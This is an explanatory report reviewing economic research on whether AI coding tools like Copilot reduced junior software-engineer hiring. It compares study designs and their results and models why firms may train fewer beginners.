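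Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers, even when employers treat every age the same. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks unless employers replace the people who turn 26, but older groups keep gaining workers as younger colleagues age into them. If a profession has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals cuts the youngest group by 25%, from 400 to 300, and leaves the group aged 26 to 30 at 500. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a similar argument in other research.

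So an age gap alone is poor evidence of AI's effect. But the payroll study compared young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and ageing shrinks both groups. Ageing creates a gap between them only if hiring fell further in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did, because those jobs are more sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements for more exposed jobs also fell further in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

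In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates but is hardly exposed to AI. They also split occupations into a more rate-sensitive half and a less rate-sensitive half. In both halves, young people's employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the average job.

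Both sides rely on the same research, by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that interest rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data on individual occupations, which is the more direct test because the jobs that older technology could automate aren't necessarily the ones exposed to generative AI. They acknowledge that their test is limited because the data group occupations broadly and don't show whether young workers are more sensitive to rates than others in the same job.

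The critics were at least partly right about timing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for everything that affected each firm as a whole in a given month, the fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that something besides AI probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

Later changes are harder to blame on interest rates. In the latest version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI kept widening until June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms, so the correction of overhiring in that industry can't explain all of it. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in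 jobs where people mostly use it as an aid. Neither interest rates nor overhiring would obviously produce that pattern.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, instead blames a labour market in which companies hire and dismiss few people, according to Fortune. Such a market would hurt beginners in every occupation, but it doesn't explain why beginners in jobs exposed to AI have done worse.

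Data from job advertisements are less consistent than payroll data. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior advertisements in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that the junior ones stabilised sooner. The Indeed figures for technology jobs described earlier show a deeper fall for junior and standard titles than for senior ones, but they cover fewer occupations and start from a different date. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) mentions another study in which advertisements fell further in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly further for juniors. It also notes that AI's apparent effect becomes much weaker in some settings once researchers account for remote work, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the effect they found remains.

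### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Comparisons between occupations can't show how much of the fall AI caused, because anything else that hit AI-exposed occupations after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Comparing companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't can also mislead. In Raymond and Dillon's data, the firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022, before the business version was on sale. In a simple comparison with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring falls by about 10% but their number of technical staff rises by about 7%, so AI seems to reduce employment on one measure and increase it on the other.

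To compare firms that adopted Copilot earlier or later for reasons unrelated to hiring, Raymond and Dillon used the scheduled reviews in contracts for GitHub Enterprise, a service that large companies use to store and review code. GitHub Enterprise isn't an AI tool, and all 5,414 firms were already customers. At each review, typically once a year, the firm's purchasing team meets GitHub's sales staff. A firm can buy a new product at any time, but it is easier to do so during a review because the legal, security and finance staff it needs are already involved.

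GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's December 2022 records, so no firm could have chosen its date with the product's effects in mind.

Suppose one bank has its review in February 2023 and a similar bank has its review in November. By October, only the first has had a convenient chance to buy Copilot. If the first is now hiring fewer developers than the second, and the two would otherwise have hired the same number, Copilot is the likely reason. Raymond and Dillon made this comparison across all the firms, using monthly records of hiring and departures drawn mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

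Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff, but the early ones were larger because GitHub's sales teams had originally signed up the biggest customers early in the year. Large and small firms may have been on different paths, but the results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed trends to differ by size and industry.

### From reviewed firms to firms that adopted

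Some firms already had Copilot when they reached a review, and others still didn't want it. The average effect of a review therefore includes many firms whose decision didn't change. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon divided the review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption, much like dividing the effect of a bootcamp offer by the share of people who accepted it, as in the earlier lottery example.

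A year after a review, the estimates were:

| | All technical hires | Junior software engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the review on hiring, in log points | −0.073 | −0.108 |
| Effect of the review on the share of firms with Copilot | +21.5 percentage points | +21.1 percentage points |
| Hiring effect divided by adoption effect, in log points | −0.340 | −0.513 |
| The same effect as a percentage | −29% | −40% |
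| Plausible range | −61% to +9% | −72% to +1% |

Log points are close to percentages when changes are small but not when they are large, so the last step converts them:

e^(−0.340) − 1 = −0.29

The paper's most prominent figures suggest a larger fall than 29%. Raymond and Dillon say in their introduction that reviewed firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and their hiring was 7.6% lower, which would suggest a fall of 38% among adopters. Those figures come from monthly data, in which the adoption effect is 19.3 points and the correct conversion gives a fall of 34%. The 29% comes from quarterly data and the 21.5-point adoption effect.

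Before Copilot, the average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter. By these estimates, reaching a review reduced that to about 51, and adopting Copilot because of the review reduced it to about 39. Actual hiring across firms with and without Copilot also fell from about 55 to 39 a quarter between 2022 and 2024, but that fall had many causes, and the match between the figures is a coincidence.

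The 29% estimate for adopters is very imprecise. The plausible range runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, which includes no effect. The monthly data give slightly stronger evidence of an effect, as the drop in hiring after a review is statistically significant in the eleventh and twelfth months.

The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. If firms set their staffing budgets at about the same time as their GitHub reviews, hiring might have fallen even without Copilot. To check, Raymond and Dillon pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, before the business version existed, and found no significant effect. But this doesn't rule out a budget effect, because they could follow firms for only two quarters after the pretend reviews, and the real effect appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, the estimated effect was −0.033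 log points for the pretend reviews and −0.050 for the real ones, and neither differs clearly from zero.

Accountant hiring is a more convincing check. A general hiring freeze or sudden enthusiasm for office AI should have reduced it too, but it didn't change significantly after a review.

### Fewer juniors in jobs that are mostly coding

Raymond and Dillon's best evidence that AI was responsible comes from which jobs shrank. They used an AI model to estimate, from descriptions of technical jobs that began between 2018 and 2022, how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining and fixing code. The average was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

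Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding and rose in the four with the least, although most of the individual estimates are imprecise. Across all eight roles, a role one standard deviation higher in coding had about 7% less junior hiring a year after a review, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Hiring of experienced staff showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52%.

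A budget cut or a rise in interest rates could easily reduce junior hiring in general, but it is less clear why either would reduce hiring of junior software engineers and not junior systems engineers at the same firms, or why the drop would follow the date of a GitHub review. The argument about ageing doesn't explain the drop either, because Raymond and Dillon counted new hires by job seniority, not employees by age.

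Firms didn't replace their existing staff. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, didn't change significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Advertisements for technical jobs fell by about 14% after a review, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and the time they stayed open didn't detectably change. These results suggest that firms wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find them.

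The junior engineers whom firms still hired had about the same education as before. The share with a master's degree or doctorate fell by 1.8 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among experienced software engineers, that share rose by 4.7 points, and the time since new hires' first degree rose by about 1.3 years. So there is no sign that firms responded to Copilot by requiring postgraduate study from beginners. The study compares levels of education, not subjects, so it doesn't show whether firms became less willing to hire people without a computer science degree.

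Few of the junior hires were typical bootcamp graduates. In 2021 and 2022, about 94% of the junior software engineers whose field of study was known had a degree in engineering or information technology. The field was missing for roughly half of all technical hires, so the true share could be lower. Still, the 40% fall was mostly among people with technical degrees, and the effect on bootcamp graduates could be larger or smaller.

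### Copilot's share of the decline

Technical hiring at firms with reviews in 2023 fell by 16.1 hires a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of that fall under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every firm experienced the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of a review | About 3 | 19% |
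| Copilot reduced hiring by the same proportion at every firm that adopted it | 8.1 | 51% |

The two lower figures probably leave out some of Copilot's effect, because many firms bought it without waiting for a review. The highest figure includes those firms but is based on the assumption that they reacted like the others. They may have reacted more strongly, or less strongly if, for example, they were growing and found new work for their developers. Raymond and Dillon conclude that the wider contraction explains at least half of the drop in technical hiring.

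That is a reasonable reading, but 51% isn't a true upper limit. All three shares depend on the same imprecise estimates. The shares also cover only Copilot, so any jobs lost because of ChatGPT count as part of the wider contraction. And they cover all technical hiring, while AI's share of the fall in junior coding jobs could well be higher because Copilot seems to have affected those jobs most.

Raymond and Dillon can't divide the rest of the fall among interest rates, overhiring and tax rules. They looked for a shift in hiring to India, the most common offshore location for these firms, and found none. After a review, the estimated fall in technical hiring was slightly larger in India than in the firms' home countries, though both estimates are too imprecise to mean much. This counts against the idea that Copilot encouraged offshoring, but it doesn't show how much offshoring contributed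 to the wider decline.

The study's firms are unusually old and large, averaging 47 years old and more than 8,000 staff. A start-up that can build software more cheaply might hire more developers instead of fewer. People whom large firms turned down may have found jobs at smaller ones, so total employment may have fallen by less than estimated. But adopters could also have taken business from competitors, who then hired fewer people too.

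The estimates cover only the first year after a review, and the Copilot of that period mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents can do far more of a junior developer's work, so their effect could be larger. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the adoption data come from the company. It isn't clear which way that would bias the results, since lower hiring costs might help sell Copilot but headlines about lost jobs wouldn't.

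### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied many more firms but had to infer which used AI. Their data, which they have since extended, cover about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

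The estimate comes from a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that adopted AI with the change at other firms. For example, if junior employment falls from 100 to 88 at adopters and from 100 to 97 elsewhere, the estimated effect is a loss of nine. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Junior employment followed parallel trends in the two groups from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no similar break from its earlier trend.

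As in Raymond and Dillon's study, the loss came mainly from slower hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, and again found a fall of about 9%. But a firm that had hired too many people in 2021 might cut back on juniors and keep its seniors, and in this comparison those cuts would look like an effect of AI. They tested whether junior employment at adopters had been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that it had. There is no equally direct test for overhiring, although the parallel trends before 2023 are some reassurance.

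A bigger worry is that the fall began in the first quarter of 2023, before many of these firms had advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over, which would be cheaper than hiring people and dismissing them later, but they can't test this directly. A slump in the technology industry would also explain the early fall. A separate analysis partly addresses this problem by following each firm from the date it first advertised for an AI specialist. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

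Even if AI caused the whole 9%, the direct effect on the job market would be small. Adopters account for about 16% of employment in the data. If they have the same share of junior jobs, the loss is about 1.4% of all junior jobs (0.09 × 0.16). The true effect could be larger because many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist. Counting them as non-adopters makes the estimated difference too small.

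### Denmark and an opposite result for Copilot

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it had fallen no further at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't.

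They were able to put a limit on AI's contribution. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. At those workplaces, the largest fall consistent with the data was about a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of employment. Across all workplaces, this comes to at most

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so chatbot adoption could explain at most about a quarter of it. That upper limit is within Raymond and Dillon's range of 10% to 51%, though one study measures employment in 11 occupations and the other measures technical hiring. The findings of "no effect" and "a 29% fall" therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

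Most of the 11 occupations in the Danish study, such as teachers and office clerks, involve little programming. If AI mainly reduced hiring for junior coding jobs, an average across all 11 could easily hide it. The estimates for software developers alone also show no significant effect, but they are much less precise.

Encouraging employees to use a chatbot is also a weaker change than buying a coding tool for most of a company's developers. And the comparison misses anything that affects both kinds of workplace. If employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve, the study would find no difference between adopters and non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the economy.

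The most direct contradiction comes from another study of Copilot. Baird, Carpanelli and two colleagues found in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* that firms that adopted Copilot were about 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. Carpanelli told Probabl in an interview, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, that the data cover tens of thousands of companies over six years. The researchers work at LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft.

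The studies may conflict partly because they measure hiring differently. A firm that goes from hiring six engineers every other month to hiring two every month is more likely to hire in a given month, but it hires a third fewer people. Raymond and Dillon found no change in whether firms hired any technical staff, only in how many. Firms that adopt Copilot may also be growing faster than other firms, as the adopters in Raymond and Dillon's study were before Copilot launched. Baird and colleagues report an association, so the higher chance of hiring may partly reflect which firms buy Copilot.

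### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | Main result for young or junior workers | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations more and less exposed to AI | Employment 19% below the level that would have kept pace | Anything else that hit exposed occupations |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that did and didn't advertise for AI specialists | Employment down about 9% | Differences between the firms, and unrecorded use of AI |
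| Baird and colleagues | Firms before and after adopting Copilot, and firms without it | Entry-level hiring more likely | Growing firms may be more likely to adopt |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots | No detectable effect | Effects shared by both groups, and few coding jobs |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | Junior software engineer hiring down about 40% | Imprecise estimates, and large firms only |

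Studies of exposure tend to find larger effects than studies of adoption, though there are exceptions in both groups. Exposure studies can easily exaggerate the tools' effect because they also pick up other influences on an occupation, such as interest rates, overhiring and firms' expectations about AI. Adoption studies only compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, so they leave out the effects that expectations and competition have on all firms, and could understate AI's total effect.

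Other exposure studies are split. Researchers have found declines among young workers in Sweden as well as the United States, but *Will AI Replace Juniors?* also cites work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found no distinct fall in junior hiring, or no rise in unemployment, after chatbots appeared. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that firms in Britain with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a comparison that found weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees, which suggests that part of the problem has little to do with office work or AI.

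Whether a study counts hires or staff matters as much as which comparison it makes. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month. Hiring fell 7.6% after a review, which means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the number of technical staff fell 1.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who looked only at staff numbers after one year would have reported no effect, although beginners were already finding fewer openings.

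Of these designs, the comparison of contract dates best accounts for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. Its estimates are imprecise, but more data could help. Software companies sell new AI products through the same scheduled reviews, so researchers could reuse the method to measure the effect of coding agents.

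## Why would firms hire fewer juniors if AI makes juniors more productive?

AI can make junior developers faster and still give firms less reason to hire them, because a senior developer with a coding agent can now do much of the work that firms used to give beginners. That work also helped pay for beginners' training. Cheaper software could create enough new work to make up for this, but the new jobs might go mainly to experienced developers. Economists have explained how these effects could work, but they have much weaker evidence on how large they are.

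### What a senior can now do without a junior

Beginners' first tasks depend mostly on codified knowledge, which people can write down, such as how to query a database. AI handles these tasks well but has more trouble with tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the job.

Suppose that, before AI, a senior developer needs 16 hours to build online cancellation for the dental clinics. A junior takes four days and needs three hours of the senior's help, so delegating the task saves the senior 13 hours, or just over three hours per day of the junior's work. With an AI agent, the senior can build and check the feature in four hours. The junior, using the same agent, takes one day and needs two hours of help. The junior is now four times as fast, but saves the senior only two hours a day.

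This is task substitution. The junior competes with the cheapest other way of getting the work done, and AI has made that cheaper too.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for the result. It argues that AI has mainly reduced the work of building, and cites research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. A beginner's job may consist mostly of building, while senior jobs also include plenty of deciding and delivering. That fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that after firms bought Copilot, the drop in hiring was concentrated in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding.

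### Cheaper software and the demand for developers

When software costs less to build, people may want more of it. A reminder system that isn't worth $10,000 to a small clinic might be worth $7,000. Whether this creates more work for developers overall depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 2, a 1% price cut raises the amount people buy by about 2%.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of software by 30%, and the price falls by 30% as well. Buyers then want 0.7^(−e) times as much software, and each unit takes 0.7 times as much labour. The total demand for labour changes by the factor

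0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1 − e)

| Price elasticity, *e* | Software bought | Developer labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | No change |
| 2 | +104% | +43% |

The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost, that wages stay the same and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If firms pass on only half the saving, the price falls by 15%, and the demand for labour falls by about 3% even with an elasticity of 2.

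It also treats all developers as interchangeable. Suppose an industry employs 100 developers, 20 of them juniors. With an elasticity of 2, total employment grows to 143. If juniors' share meanwhile drops from 20% to 10%, their number falls to about 14, a drop of almost 30% even though the industry employs more developers overall.

The best evidence that *e* is above 1 is historical. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports that inflation-adjusted output per American developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers rose. It reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

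This isn't an estimate of the elasticity, because people also bought more software as they got smartphones and shopped and banked online more, and they might have done so even if software hadn't become cheaper. Bessen also warns that demand can stop growing. Falling cloth prices increased employment in textiles for more than a century, until people had all the cloth they wanted and further price cuts hardly raised sales.

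AI as Normal Technology also argues that demand for software is highly elastic and far from saturated. But it cites an estimate that, since ChatGPT's release, employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that is right, demand hasn't yet grown enough to offset the labour saved, perhaps because prices haven't fallen as much as costs.

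*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand. Its estimates of elasticity are GPT-5.4's judgements of how buyers would respond to a 10% price cut over two to three years, not measurements. OpenAI also has an interest in people believing that AI creates work.

Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new applications was flat, which suggests that demand does not grow much when software becomes easier to produce. But much of the unmet demand may be for companies' internal software, which app marketplaces don't cover. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls the long-run response of demand an open empirical question, which seems right, since an elasticity above 1 is plausible but nobody has a reliable figure.

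### Easy tasks, hard tasks and who can do the job

Computers automated routine work for both bookkeepers and inventory clerks in the United States, with opposite effects on their inflation-adjusted pay (Autor and Thompson, *Expertise*, 2025).

| Occupation | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Typical hourly pay in 1980 | Typical hourly pay in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
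| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of tasks left for people. Computers took over bookkeepers' easier tasks, such as basic record keeping, and left them to solve problems. Fewer people could do the job, and its pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and shelf-stacking. More people could do that job, so employment rose and pay fell.

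The argument assumes that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks. To test the argument, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, using rare, specialised words as a sign of expertise, and found the same pattern. They acknowledge that employment in jobs like bookkeeping could also have fallen because demand for the work ran out. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity above 1.

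Coding fits both patterns, depending on who is doing it. For the physiotherapist who wanted a website for treatment notes, writing code was the hard part, and AI has removed it. Making small tools like this resembles inventory work, because more people can now do it. For a professional developer, writing a routine feature was one of the easier parts of the job. Developers still have to do the harder parts, such as finding out what the clinic needs and noticing that one patient can read another's notes.

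Developer jobs in companies therefore look more like bookkeeping for now. Raymond and Dillon found fewer junior hires and better-educated senior hires, which fits this pattern, though pay has changed much less than employment. The pattern could reverse if agents become better than most developers at checking code. They would then have taken over a hard task, and the theory would predict more people entering the job at lower pay.

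### When a junior is worth hiring

A firm that cares only about profit should hire a junior if

present output + expected later value > wage + senior time

Present output is what the junior's work is worth to the firm now, given the other ways it could get the work done. Expected later value is what the firm would gain once the junior is trained, multiplied by the chance they stay. Senior time is the cost of the hours experienced colleagues spend helping the junior and reviewing their work.

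Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year and needs five hours of a senior's time a week. At $100 an hour for 48 weeks, that time costs $24,000. Before AI, the junior's work in the first year is worth $90,000. The firm will gain another $40,000 over the following years if the junior stays, but the chance of that is 50%, so the expected later value is $20,000.

With AI, the junior makes 40% more changes to the code. But each change is worth 40% less to the firm, because a senior with an agent could make it cheaply. The value of the junior's output therefore falls from $90,000 to $75,600 ($90,000 × 1.4 × 0.6).

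| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present output | $90,000 | $75,600 |
| Expected later value | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wage | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Senior time | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Gain or loss from hiring | +$6,000 | −$8,400 |

These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the answer. With a 40% rise in output, the firm breaks even if each change loses exactly a third of its value. If the new software is so valuable that the firm wants more than its seniors can produce, each change may lose much less than that, and the junior is worth hiring.

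### Training someone who can leave

In this example, the hire would be worthwhile if the firm could be sure of keeping the junior. The later value would be the full $40,000, turning the $8,400 loss into an $11,600 gain. When a trained developer leaves, that value goes to the next employer, or to the developer in higher pay. The first firm doesn't receive it, so it turns down a hire that would benefit the industry as a whole.

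Long before AI, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take to a rival. Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that juniors' routine work used to pay for their training. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, so it recovered the cost of training before the lawyer could leave. If AI does the reviews, the firm has to pay for the training itself and hope the lawyer stays.

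AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and seniors more to teach. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model the balance between the two effects using the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above about 2.72 (Euler's number, unrelated to the elasticity above), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

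For example, suppose a novice who can just beat AI produces $60,000 a year and an expert using AI produces $240,000. The ratio is 4, so training is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $120,000 to beat it, while experts' output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and training is no longer guaranteed. If the same advance also raises experts' output to $360,000, the ratio is 3 and training is still safe. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) points out that to find the real ratio, a firm would have to measure what its best-trained people produce with AI and what AI produces on its own.

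A junior could solve the problem by paying for the training, but few have the money, and tacit knowledge is poor security for a loan because banks can't repossess it. Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that juniors therefore work for lower wages in exchange for training. In Ide's model, wages can't fall below zero, but real juniors have rent to pay, so the lowest wage they can accept is well above that.

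In Ide's model, AI could also damage training without reducing the number of junior jobs. Suppose an excellent developer works with five juniors, who all become excellent too. AI then takes over some of the routine tasks, and the developer needs only three juniors. The other two find jobs with weaker developers, learn less and later pass on less. Output rises immediately, but good practice spreads more slowly. The excellent developer has no reason to prevent this, because they get no share of the juniors' future earnings.

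AI could have the opposite effect if it reduces the supervision each project needs. If the excellent developer can then run two projects with three juniors on each, six juniors learn from that developer instead of five. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of training places better than a gain, but nobody has yet tracked which mentors juniors end up with.

These are models, and software differs from law because people can learn a good deal of it from free courses and open-source projects. Still, Ide cites evidence for two of the main assumptions from a study of engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, so other firms got part of the benefit.

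### Where the next senior developers come from

In March 2026, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed developers in South Korea about this problem for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*. They spoke to six senior software engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who were about to look for work. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes.

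The seniors generally said AI let them do work they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" the founder asked. The founder had learned the trade through routine coding and debugging, and said nobody had solved the question of who would become the next senior. The interview took place within nine months of the cuts, too soon for a shortage of experienced staff to appear.

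By contrast, one senior at a large company said juniors' work and learning had hardly changed. Another said their team gives newcomers a tiny task, such as adding a missing full stop to a live product, and has them take it through review and release before they move on to larger problems. Yu and Moon suggest that juniors lose less where a company has formal training, but acknowledge that their sample can't confirm this.

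The study can't show how common any of this is. Yu and Moon found the participants through their own contacts, and everyone had studied computer science or electrical and computer engineering. The study also took place in South Korea, where AI use is unusually high and large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting beginners in groups. The "juniors" hadn't started work, so the evidence about what juniors learn on the job comes entirely from seniors.

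Firms that hire fewer juniors might not notice a shortage of senior developers for years. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior developers. Each year 50 leave, and 50 people who started as juniors five years earlier replace them. If firms halve junior hiring today, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for five years, then falls by 25 a year. After ten years there are 875. Firms could then offer seniors more money, but training new ones would take another five years.

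If agents can do most senior work by then, there may be no shortage, and firms that stopped training juniors will have saved money. A firm that expects this should put a low value on what a junior might do in five years, which is another reason not to hire one now.

### If AI makes juniors cheaper to train

AI could also make juniors worth hiring sooner by answering questions they would otherwise take to a senior colleague. In the example above, cutting the cost of senior time from $24,000 to $12,000 turns the loss of $8,400 into a gain of $3,600, even though the junior's work is still worth less than before AI. Faster learning would also help, because the firm would get more useful work from the junior before they left.

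DX's figures on shorter onboarding fit this argument, though they don't measure how much new hires understand. AI saves senior developers time on answering questions, but reviewing the extra code changes juniors make could use up that time.

The fall in junior hiring after firms bought Copilot suggests that substitution was stronger at first, at least in large firms. But those estimates cover each firm for only a year, and a firm could stop needing juniors for routine coding well before it learns to train them with AI. Baird and colleagues also found the opposite result for entry-level hiring, which is another reason for caution.

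To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to record how many hours seniors spend on each junior, how much of the junior's work others have to redo, and how soon the junior can handle a feature alone. They would also have to follow juniors who change employers, since much of the value of training appears in later jobs. If cheaper training has the larger effect, firms that adopt agents should eventually hire more juniors per senior and promote them sooner. If substitution has the larger effect, the number of juniors per senior should keep falling even where AI helps juniors learn quickly. A large employer could test part of this by randomly choosing which teams use agents to train their new developers, then comparing senior hours and the juniors' unaided work two years later.

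## What do employers now want from beginners, and can short courses still supply it?

Employers want beginners who can direct an AI tool and check its output, and they still expect sound programming skills. Short courses can teach much of this, but they can't teach the judgement that comes from experience, which some employers now also seem to expect. At the bootcamp with the best recent records, the share of graduates who found developer jobs within a year fell from 2022 to 2023. Many other schools have closed or changed what they sell.

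### Junior jobs with different tasks

Firms seem to have responded to AI both by advertising fewer junior jobs and by changing what those jobs involve. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025. It used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge which ones generative AI could greatly speed up. The average score for these tasks rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

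From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from a shift in hiring towards jobs that AI could help with less. Another 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest came from the two combined. The shift in hiring accounted for 71% of the decline in senior advertisements. In junior ones, both changes contributed substantially, so a beginner may find fewer openings and different duties under a familiar job title.

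The study covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show how much junior developer jobs have changed. Employers can also rewrite a job advertisement without changing the work.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), a hiring experiment, includes a sample advertisement for a software job. It asks for a two-year degree in computer science or a related field, or at least three years of professional experience. Applicants also need a portfolio, knowledge of Git and a modern programming language, and a strong understanding of data structures and algorithms. A bootcamp graduate with a history degree could have most of those skills but would have neither the required degree nor the three years of experience. One sample can't show how common such requirements are. Raymond and Dillon found that the level of degree firms wanted rose after Copilot adoption only among experienced hires, so there is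 no clear sign that AI has raised it for juniors.

### What hiring managers look for

For *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people who hire software engineers and 56 university teachers to rate the same 12 skills. Both groups gave high ratings to judging AI's output critically, using AI tools responsibly and learning independently. Among the teachers, 93% rated judging AI's output as very or extremely important, while 39% gave writing code the same rating.

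About 57% of teachers considered graduating students proficient at writing code, but only about 23% considered them proficient at judging code written by AI. Employers saw larger weaknesses than teachers did, and the two groups disagreed most about foundational skills unrelated to AI. A course that adds lessons on prompting but cuts debugging practice could therefore make its graduates less attractive to employers.

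*What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) similarly treats effective use of AI as an additional skill that depends on deep knowledge of software engineering. It also says that developers at smaller companies may need to turn business needs into technical requirements and interpret users' feedback. On the dental clinics' website, that would include asking what receptionists do with a cancelled appointment before telling an agent to build the feature.

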